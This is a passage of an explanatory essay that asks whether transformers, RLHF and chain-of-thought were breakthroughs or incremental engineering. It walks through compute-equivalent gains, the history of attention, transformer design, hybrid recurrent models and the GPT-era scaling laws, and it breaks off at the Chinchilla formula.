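# Were transformers, RLHF and chain-of-thought breakthroughs or incremental engineering?

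## What the question asks and how an advance can be judged

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Since 2017 such models have gone from completing short passages to writing working software and solving competition problems in mathematics. Accounts of this progress usually center on four advances. Some researchers regard these as new ideas without which progress would have stalled, and others as refinements that allowed growing amounts of computing power to produce the gains.

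The *transformer* is a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, and most leading models now use it. Its attention mechanism lets the model weigh how much each part of the text so far matters for the next prediction.

*Instruction tuning* trains a model further on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Developers often add *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

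A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that large models, without further training, solved more multi-step problems when the prompt contained worked examples of such steps.

*Reinforcement learning for reasoning* trains a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This teaches the model to produce useful chains of thought. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, drew wide attention to the method.

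### Two views of the record

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. According to the *pure-scaling view*, recent progress came mainly from applying more compute and data to methods that barely changed. The view gains support if older methods come close to today's results when given today's compute and data, and loses support if they would still lack some abilities at any budget a company could afford.

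On the *new-ideas view*, progress has repeatedly depended on new methods that more scale would not have replaced. Its defenders need examples of methods that did what ten or a hundred times more compute would not have done. The view is weaker if each proposed method turns out to have improved results only about as much as a few months of growth in spending would have, or if several groups reached the same idea as soon as they had the chips to test it.

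Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed 60–95% of the gains in text prediction to scaling and the rest to better algorithms. That favours the pure-scaling view, but the study covered only the first stage of training. It left out chain-of-thought prompting and improvements in fine-tuning, so its figure doesn't cover three of the four advances. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later-stage training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs. This change doesn't clearly favour either side, since extra compute at the time of use is still compute.

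Part of the dispute is about how to classify gains. Ho and colleagues allow that the transformer may have been a convenient way to use more compute, in which case some of the gains they attribute to scale would not have happened without it. People who disagree about whether to credit those gains to scaling or to a new idea may still agree on the facts.

The answer matters to forecasters. If progress mostly follows compute, they can project it from spending and chip supply, and a limit on either would slow it. If progress depends on new methods, they must also estimate how often such methods appear, and they have only a handful of past cases to base that estimate on.

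### Compute, training stages and loss

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They usually estimate that a training run takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. Roughly two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 2 billion parameters that processes 83 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP to train.

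*Pre-training* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. *Post-training* is all later training, including instruction tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and its compute is harder to count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the six-operation rule to pre-training, but for reinforcement learning it adds up the compute used to generate sample answers, run a fixed reference model over them, and update the model on the result.

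The ratio of pre-training to post-training compute depends on the unit. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open model, reports about 235,000 hours of processor time for pre-training and about 4,000 for post-training, a ratio of nearly 60 to 1. In FLOP the ratio is about 150 to 1, because the chips ran at well below 10% of their peak speed during post-training, against 21% in pre-training. Counting operations therefore understates how much processor time post-training takes. The split also differs between models. According to one analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model.

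*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position in a test text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, 10 in this example, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower is better for both.

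A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rearranged one such law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, to give the compute C that a transformer needs to reach a loss L:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. By this formula, 10²¹ FLOP gives a loss of about 2.33 and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP gives a loss of about 2.21, so perplexity falls from 10.3 to 9.1. Quadrupling the compute lowers the loss only slightly, which is one reason researchers prefer to express an improvement in terms of compute.

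### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. Suppose a new method reaches a loss of 2.21 with 1 × 10²¹ FLOP. An old method that follows the formula above needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the gain is 4.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the gain from a new method on any performance metric, including loss. The old and new methods are both scored at the same compute C, and then one estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's score. The gain is C′/C. Both methods must be run as well as their compute allows, because a badly run baseline will make the gain look too large.

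*Effective compute* expresses the same comparison by multiplying actual training compute by the efficiency gain from better methods and data. The new method's run of 10²¹ FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the old method's standard. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the improvement as a shift of the whole curve that links compute to capability. The simplest case is an equal shift at all sizes, but some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they change with the size of the training run.

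In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a rough scale for judging the size of a gain. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times their compute, sometimes find ones worth about 2 times, and very occasionally find one worth about 10 times. A gain of 4 falls between the last two. He published no data behind these figures, but he has seen more such experiments than most people who write on the subject.

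The measure has weaknesses that matter for the four advances. A gain applies only to the test on which it was measured. Davidson and colleagues found that letting a model retrieve similar passages while it predicts text improved results as much as using more than 43 times the training compute on one dataset, but less on others. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, which tends to improve performance broadly. Many published gains are also only lower bounds. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics with about a twentieth of the training compute, so its gain on those tests was above 20, but how far above is unknown. The measure also ignores the cost of running the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting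 needs no extra training but makes each answer about ten times as expensive.

### Four meanings of "breakthrough"

People who call an advance a breakthrough may mean any of four things. The most measurable is the size of the gain, which can be expressed as how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. Measuring this requires naming the old method and the test and, where the gain depends on scale, stating the size of the run.

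A breakthrough can also be a jump in performance well beyond what the past trend would have led one to expect. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600. If it stands at 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and longer ones "large".

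Language modelling moves so fast that few advances could pass this test. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold efficiency gain equals sixteen months of ordinary progress. A 200-fold gain would equal about five years, roughly the size of the 2007 jump in machine chess that AI Impacts describes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A ten-year jump would take a gain of about 33,000-fold. Choosing the trend line also takes judgement, and a jump in performance is weak evidence of better methods if spending jumped in the same year. Ho and colleagues therefore compared the rate of efficiency improvement before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017 and concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though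 they noted that their data could not rule out smaller ones.

Another test is whether the advance brought an ability that more compute would not have given in reasonable time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of notable models grows about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 4 saves about a year of waiting, and a gain of 1,000 saves about five. If the old method's performance levels off below the new one's, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, because no amount of compute closes the difference. The measure may also fail to capture what an advance contributes. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who says he has never trained a large language model, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that RLHF and long reasoning can't really be quantified as efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues likewise treat instruction tuning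 as a change in what a model is good for, which leaves the cost of pre-training unchanged.

The remaining sense concerns how soon somebody else would have found the idea if its discoverers had not. This is the hardest of the four to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the discovery. Independent discovery by several groups at about the same time is good evidence that an idea was ready to be found. Quick imitation after publication is much weaker evidence, since an idea can be hard to think of but easy to copy.

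A late discovery does not prove that the idea was difficult, either. In 2022 researchers corrected a mistake in how developers had been dividing compute between model size and data. Byrnes suggests that the correction came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If so, a lack of compute delayed the correction. The judgement also depends on how finely one divides an advance. A comment in the forum discussion *There were no continuous language model scaling laws before the transformer architecture* dates attention to three years before the transformer and describes the transformer paper as a combination of several ideas, some of which might have been much more readily available than others.

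An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A laboratory finds a way to train models to check their own arithmetic, using 1% more training compute. Loss on ordinary text does not change, but accuracy on long sums rises from 20% to 80%. Extrapolation suggests that the old method would need 1,000 times the compute to reach that level. Within three months, three other laboratories that were already running the same experiment publish the same result.

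The technique gives no compute-equivalent gain on text prediction, but on arithmetic it matches a 1,000-fold increase in compute. The arithmetic benchmark shows a break in trend, while an index that averages dozens of tests barely moves. If budgets kept growing at the present rate, scaling alone would have produced the ability in about five years, which matters to a company but is a short time historically. Other laboratories would have had the idea by the summer without the one that came first. Someone who credits new ideas would cite the gain on arithmetic, and someone who credits scaling alone would cite the unchanged loss and the three rival laboratories.

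## The transformer, 2014 to 2018

Before 2017, most neural networks that processed text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a running summary of what it has read. It computes each new state from the current token and the previous state: h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}). A popular version was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its learned gates control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step, which helps it carry information across many tokens.

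Recurrent networks are slow to train. The state at token 500 depends on the state at token 499, and so on back to the first, so a computer has to take 500 steps in order however many processors it has. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. Developers can use more of that capacity by training on many texts in parallel, but long texts take up more memory, so fewer fit. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave this constraint as their reason for abandoning recurrence when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

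### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

The translation models of 2014 used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and another, the decoder, to write the translation from that vector. Quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck. They kept all the encoder's states, one for each source word, and let the decoder draw on them separately for each word it wrote.

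The method has three steps. Before writing word i, a small neural network compares the decoder's previous state s_{i−1} with each encoder state h_j and produces a score e_ij. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The decoder receives a weighted average of the encoder states, c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j. In one example, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme". The French article depends on the noun that follows, and the weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man".

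Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same English–French data for about five days each. They scored the translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one without attention scored 17.82 and the one with it scored 26.75. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the 50-word model without attention. Longer training raised the attention model's score to 28.45. Moses, a conventional phrase-based system, scored higher overall, at 33.30, but lower on sentences with no unknown words. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU points over systems without attention on translation between English and German.

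Attention did nothing for training speed, however, because the encoder and decoder were still recurrent.

### The 2017 design step by step

Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, removed the recurrence and built the whole network around attention. In a recurrent translation model, the decoder attends to the encoder. In the transformer, each token also attends to the other tokens in the same text, which is called *self-attention*.

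The network first turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers. From this vector it computes three shorter ones by multiplying by learned matrices. The *query* represents what the token is looking for, the *key* what it can be matched on, and the *value* the information it passes on. These glosses are only a guide, since training alone decides what the vectors contain. The network compares the query of one token with the key of every token by a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For all tokens at once, with the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

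Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of the key vectors. In an invented example, the tokens are "Mary", "says" and "she", the keys have length 4, the values have length 2, and the query for "she" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| says | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
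| she | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The softmax of 3, 1 and 2 gives the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "she" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from "Mary", so the new vector for "she" carries information about the person it refers to.

Without the division by √d_k, the softmax would act on 6, 2 and 4, and "Mary" would get a weight of 0.87. Longer vectors increase the distortion. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With keys of length 64, typical scores would be around 8 in size, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the network then learns very slowly, because small changes to its parameters hardly affect the output.

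The calculation for "she" does not use the result for "says", so a GPU can compute all the rows of the matrix at once. The number of sequential steps therefore does not depend on the length of the text. A decoder also needs a mask to keep it from using words it has yet to write. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so "Mary", the first word, can attend only to itself.

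The transformer runs eight of these calculations, called *heads*, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own learned matrices and uses vectors of length 64. The transformer joins the eight outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Several heads can weight the same tokens differently, whereas a single head produces one average that blurs together the kinds of relation that matter for a token.

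Attention by itself ignores word order, since a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. The transformer therefore adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. The even entries of the position vector are sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512)) and the odd entries are the corresponding cosines, with wavelengths that vary across the vector.

After attention, every layer applies a small two-step network to each token separately. Both operations have a *residual connection*, which adds the operation's input to its output, so each operation only has to learn a correction and deep stacks remain trainable. *Layer normalisation* then rescales each vector to keep the numbers in a steady range. The encoder has six of these layers, and the decoder has six more, each with an extra attention step that uses the encoder's output.

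Most of these parts already existed:

| Part | Before the transformer | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, decoder and attention between them | Recurrent translation models, 2014 | Kept |
| Dot-product scores | In common use | Division by √d_k added |
| Self-attention | Reading comprehension, summarisation and other tasks, mostly alongside recurrence | Replaces recurrence entirely |
| Several heads | No precursor that Vaswani and colleagues name | New |
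| Position information | Learned position vectors in a convolutional model | Fixed sine and cosine formula |
| Residual connections | Image recognition, 2015 | Kept |
| Layer normalisation | Published in 2016 | Kept |

Experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" suggest that its smaller novelties mattered only a little. With one attention head instead of eight, BLEU on the development set fell from 25.8 to 24.9. Learned position vectors scored 25.7, almost the same as the sine formula. The larger step was to leave out recurrence altogether, which Jakob Uszkoreit proposed, according to the paper's note on contributions. Vaswani and colleagues cited a 2016 model that had already used attention without a recurrent network, but believed theirs was the first to do so for generating one sequence from another.

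### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues compared two sizes of transformer with published systems on standard English–German and English–French translation tests. In their table, GNMT is Google's recurrent translation system, MoE is an LSTM with many specialised sub-networks, and ConvS2S is a convolutional model from Facebook. An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models.

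| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

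The big model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, and the base model for twelve hours. On English–German, the base model beat the convolutional ensemble with about a twenty-third of the compute. That ratio overstates the transformer's advantage, because averaging several models takes a lot of compute to gain a BLEU point. One passage of the paper gives the big model's English–French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put it below the best ensemble.

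Vaswani and colleagues calculated their FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed, so the figures measure processor time. For an architecture that leaves a chip half idle, this method gives twice as many FLOPs as a count of operations would.

A stronger recurrent baseline appeared within a year. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), a Google team that included two of the transformer's creators, tested how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from the training techniques introduced with it. They gave an LSTM model several heads of attention, layer normalisation, label smoothing (a training method that discourages overconfident predictions) and a better training schedule, and rearranged its layers. The resulting model, RNMT+, scored 28.49 on English–German against 27.94 for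 their big transformer, and 41.00 against 40.73 on English–French. Google's older recurrent system had scored 24.67 on English–German, so a recurrent model could improve by nearly four points.

On the same hardware, RNMT+, an LSTM model, processed 30 examples a second per GPU, against 50 for the big transformer. Chen and colleagues compensated by training it on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16, so on English–French both took 120 hours but RNMT+ used twice the GPU time. RNMT+ needed slightly fewer operations per forward pass, though, at 28.1 billion against 31.2 billion. On translation in 2018, the transformer's advantage over a well-built recurrent model was mainly that it used the hardware more efficiently.

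### From translation to a general model

Vaswani and colleagues had also tested the transformer on one task besides translation, parsing the grammar of English sentences. With little tuning, it did better than all but one earlier system. The step to a general model came in 2018, when two groups each trained half of the translation network on ordinary text instead of translated pairs.

OpenAI's GPT, published in June 2018, used the decoder half of the transformer. A decoder's mask keeps it from using later tokens, which makes it suitable for predicting the next one. GPT learned to do this on a large collection of books. OpenAI then trained it further on labelled examples of particular tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Today's large language models descend from this decoder-only design.

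Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) pre-trained the transformer's encoder half, which has no mask, so that the vector for each word depended on the words before and after it. Adapting the model to a new task took only one extra output layer and some further training. BERT set records on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, 7.7 points above the previous best, but beat the previous best by only 1.5 points on SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension test.

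Pre-training a model once and adapting it to many tasks did not depend on the transformer. Matthew Peters and colleagues had done this with LSTMs in ELMo earlier in 2018. The transformer contributed speed, since it could process far more text than an LSTM in the same time. That mattered more for pre-training, where text was practically unlimited, than it had for translation with a few million sentence pairs.

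### The rival of May 2017

The convolutional model in the table, from *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), came out about a month before the transformer. A convolution combines each token with its nearest neighbours in a fixed window, and stacking layers widens the span. Training runs in parallel because computing one position doesn't require the result for the previous one. The model also had nearly every other ingredient of the transformer. It added position vectors to the token vectors, used residual connections, and had dot-product attention from every decoder layer to the encoder. Adding attention to four more decoder layers slowed training by only 4%.

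The convolutional model lacked self-attention, so two distant words in the same sentence could influence each other only through a stack of layers, and the number of operations needed to connect them grew with the distance between them. The decoder of the English–French model had access to only about 25 words of its own output. The transformer's self-attention connects any two positions in one step. The transformer scored 3.2 BLEU points higher on English–German, though the convolutional model had already beaten Google's recurrent system and produced translations at least nine times as fast on comparable GPUs.

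The two groups worked independently towards the same goal, as did the teams behind ByteNet and the Extended Neural GPU, two other convolutional designs that Vaswani and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that a fast, parallel replacement for recurrence was about to appear in 2017 even without the transformer. Self-attention had also been published by then, and combining it with a convolutional or feed-forward network seems a natural next experiment. It is harder to say whether the substitute would have scaled as well, because once the transformer was available, nobody had reason to run the convolutional design at a thousand times the size.

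### Attempts to improve the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than forty published modifications in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They trained models of about 223 million parameters on web text, adapted them to three tasks, and separately trained them on translation. The result may count against the view that the transformer was one of many equally good designs, since one might then expect later researchers to have found better variants quickly.

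The modifications that helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward layer or a simpler normalisation. Others helped by adding parameters or taking more time. Some came from the codebase the study used, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of implementation. To rule out mistakes of their own, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it. Narang and colleagues suggested that the other modifications may have failed to help because the original design was already close to the best possible, or because they worked only in the setting where their inventors first tried them.

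Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. They compared the accuracy of 19 modifications with a standard baseline on twelve language tests, using models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Only two produced gains that remained significant after correction for testing many methods, and one of them failed to train at the larger size. The other, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. Replacing the softmax with a different function worsened prediction loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points, so judging a change to attention by loss alone can be badly misleading.

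Both studies kept training settings fixed across variants, and developers had refined those settings on ordinary transformers, which puts new designs at a disadvantage. Even so, the results show that the 2017 design is hard to improve by changing one part. They leave open whether a network built on another principle could do as well, because both studies mostly varied parts of the transformer.

### Recurrent networks return

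Recurrence came back in a form that avoids the old limit on training speed. If the state changes by a linear formula, without a nonlinear function between steps, a computer can calculate many steps in parallel during training. Networks of this kind include xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, and state-space models such as Mamba, which borrow their formulas from control engineering. When a text doubles in length, attention needs four times as much computation, while a linear recurrent network needs only twice as much and its memory stays the same size. Software such as FlashAttention makes attention faster but doesn't change this growth rate.

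Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters for *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). At every training budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer. Its recurrent layers need less compute than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. The researchers, who include Hochreiter, develop xLSTM themselves. They compared it with a plain transformer of the type Meta released in 2023, and measured loss rather than performance on tasks. Their result shows that recurrence can compete at this scale but doesn't settle which design is better. *Mamba-3* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that its model offers a better trade-off between quality and speed than earlier linear sequence models.

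A pure recurrent model has a fixed-size state, which cannot hold every detail of a long text. Attention can retrieve any earlier token exactly, but it is poor at tracking a quantity through a long series of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with short programs. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates to a variable grew, and the recurrent model's dropped as it had to recall an item from a longer list. A hybrid with attention and recurrent layers stayed near perfect on both tests.

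Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid in which three of every four layers were recurrent. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size trained with mostly the same data and settings. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. Some results were less favourable, and on one programming test the hybrid scored slightly worse than the transformer at every stage. From smaller runs, they projected that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

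Large developers have adopted the idea. Merrill and colleagues list hybrids from NVIDIA and from the makers of Qwen and Kimi. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in which one full attention layer follows every seven layers that need less computation. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), hybrids often match or outperform attention-only models despite having few attention layers. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes them as a recent challenge to the transformer as the default.

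However, these models keep the transformer's layered structure, and their recurrent layers often reuse its queries, keys and values. The two families also overlap mathematically. *Linear attention* drops the softmax, so the sums over earlier tokens can be kept as a running total, and *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network. The leading hybrids still contain full attention layers because exact retrieval is hard with a fixed-size state, as *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains. Like the 2014 translation models, they combine recurrence with attention, though in very different proportions.

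### Was the transformer a breakthrough?

The size of the transformer's efficiency gain depends on the comparison. It looked at least ten times as efficient as the translation systems published before it. Compared with the improved LSTM of 2018, it saved at most half the processor time and no operations. Neither figure applies to larger runs on ordinary text, where the gain has to be measured separately. Ho and colleagues found that the trend sped up in 2017, which coincides with the transformer's publication, but their data cannot show that the transformer caused it.

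There is little sign that the transformer could do anything recurrent networks could not have done with a large enough budget. Recurrent networks translated as well, and they could also be pre-trained for general use, but they took too long to train. More chips let an LSTM read more texts at once, but it still has to read each text one step at a time, so recurrent networks of the old kind would have fallen further behind as training texts grew longer. In that sense, the transformer let researchers use compute that more money alone would not have made usable, which supports the new-ideas view even though the benefit came through scaling.

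The evidence suggests that someone else would soon have found the transformer. The ingredients were public, several groups were trying to remove recurrence, and one had built a model with most of the same parts a month earlier. A delay of one or two years seems more likely than five, though that is a guess. But the delay could have been longer. Researchers had proposed recurrent networks that train partly in parallel by 2016, yet that line of work did not match transformers at billions of parameters until the mid-2020s. If the convolutional and self-attention designs had also stalled, the field might have spent much of that time with slower models.

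## Scaling laws and the case for scale alone, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI trained three transformer language models, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each much larger than the last, while changing the architecture very little. Supporters of the pure-scaling view often begin their argument with this series.

### From GPT to GPT-3

| | GPT (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
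| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | Books | Web pages linked from Reddit | Filtered web crawl (60%), Reddit-linked pages (22%), books (16%), Wikipedia (3%) |
| Training compute | About 10²⁰ FLOP | About 10²¹ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Changes to the network | Decoder half of the transformer | Normalisation before each operation instead of after it, new starting values, new tokeniser | Cheaper attention in alternate layers, longer window of text |

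OpenAI reported GPT-3's compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The GPT figure is OpenAI's rough estimate. The GPT-2 figure is calculated assuming the model processed 131 billion tokens, as OpenAI's experimental models of similar size did in 2020.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes its method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's. The data changed more than the network did. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of crawled web text down to 570 gigabytes by selecting pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates. They also gave the better sources extra weight, so training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

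To isolate the effect of size, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mixture of 300 billion tokens. Differences among them can't come from better data or a better design.

### In-context learning

GPT needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried describing the task in the prompt instead, and the results were poor. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

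GPT-3 could often pick up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt gave a few English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, the model would continue with the French. Brown and colleagues call this *in-context learning*. They call a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot", one with a single example "one-shot", and one with as many examples as fit, usually 10 to 100, "few-shot".

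The clearest evidence that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt depends on a model's size comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end after one word, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt to show that the answer was a single word. The examples lowered accuracy by almost 20 points in the smallest model, which had the same design and training text as GPT-3, but raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. The previous record was 68.0%.

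On TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with many, beating models trained specifically for such questions. But on Natural Questions it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a specially trained model with 11 billion parameters. It also did badly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

In-context learning is the strongest example of an ability that came with size, because OpenAI added no training stage to produce it. On most tasks, though, performance improved gradually across the eight model sizes. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. A filtering fault also left some test questions in the training text, but the researchers found little effect on most scores.

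### The first scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would be better. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a transformer's loss follows a power law, so that each doubling of a resource cuts the loss by a fixed percentage. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of distinct text. They then fitted one formula for each of the three resources, which holds when the other two are plentiful:

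L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076), and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

Most details of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model shaped like GPT-2, with 48 narrower layers. The choice between a transformer and an LSTM did matter, because LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers but fell behind on the later ones.

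Kaplan and colleagues also found that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents above, since the one for data is larger than the one for parameters. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues therefore concluded that compute is best used to train a very large model and stop when its loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

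GPT-3 tested the law at far greater scale. Brown and colleagues found that the loss continued to follow a power law as compute increased another hundredfold, with at most a slight departure.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later DeepMind, Google's AI research company, came to a different division of the budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

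L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

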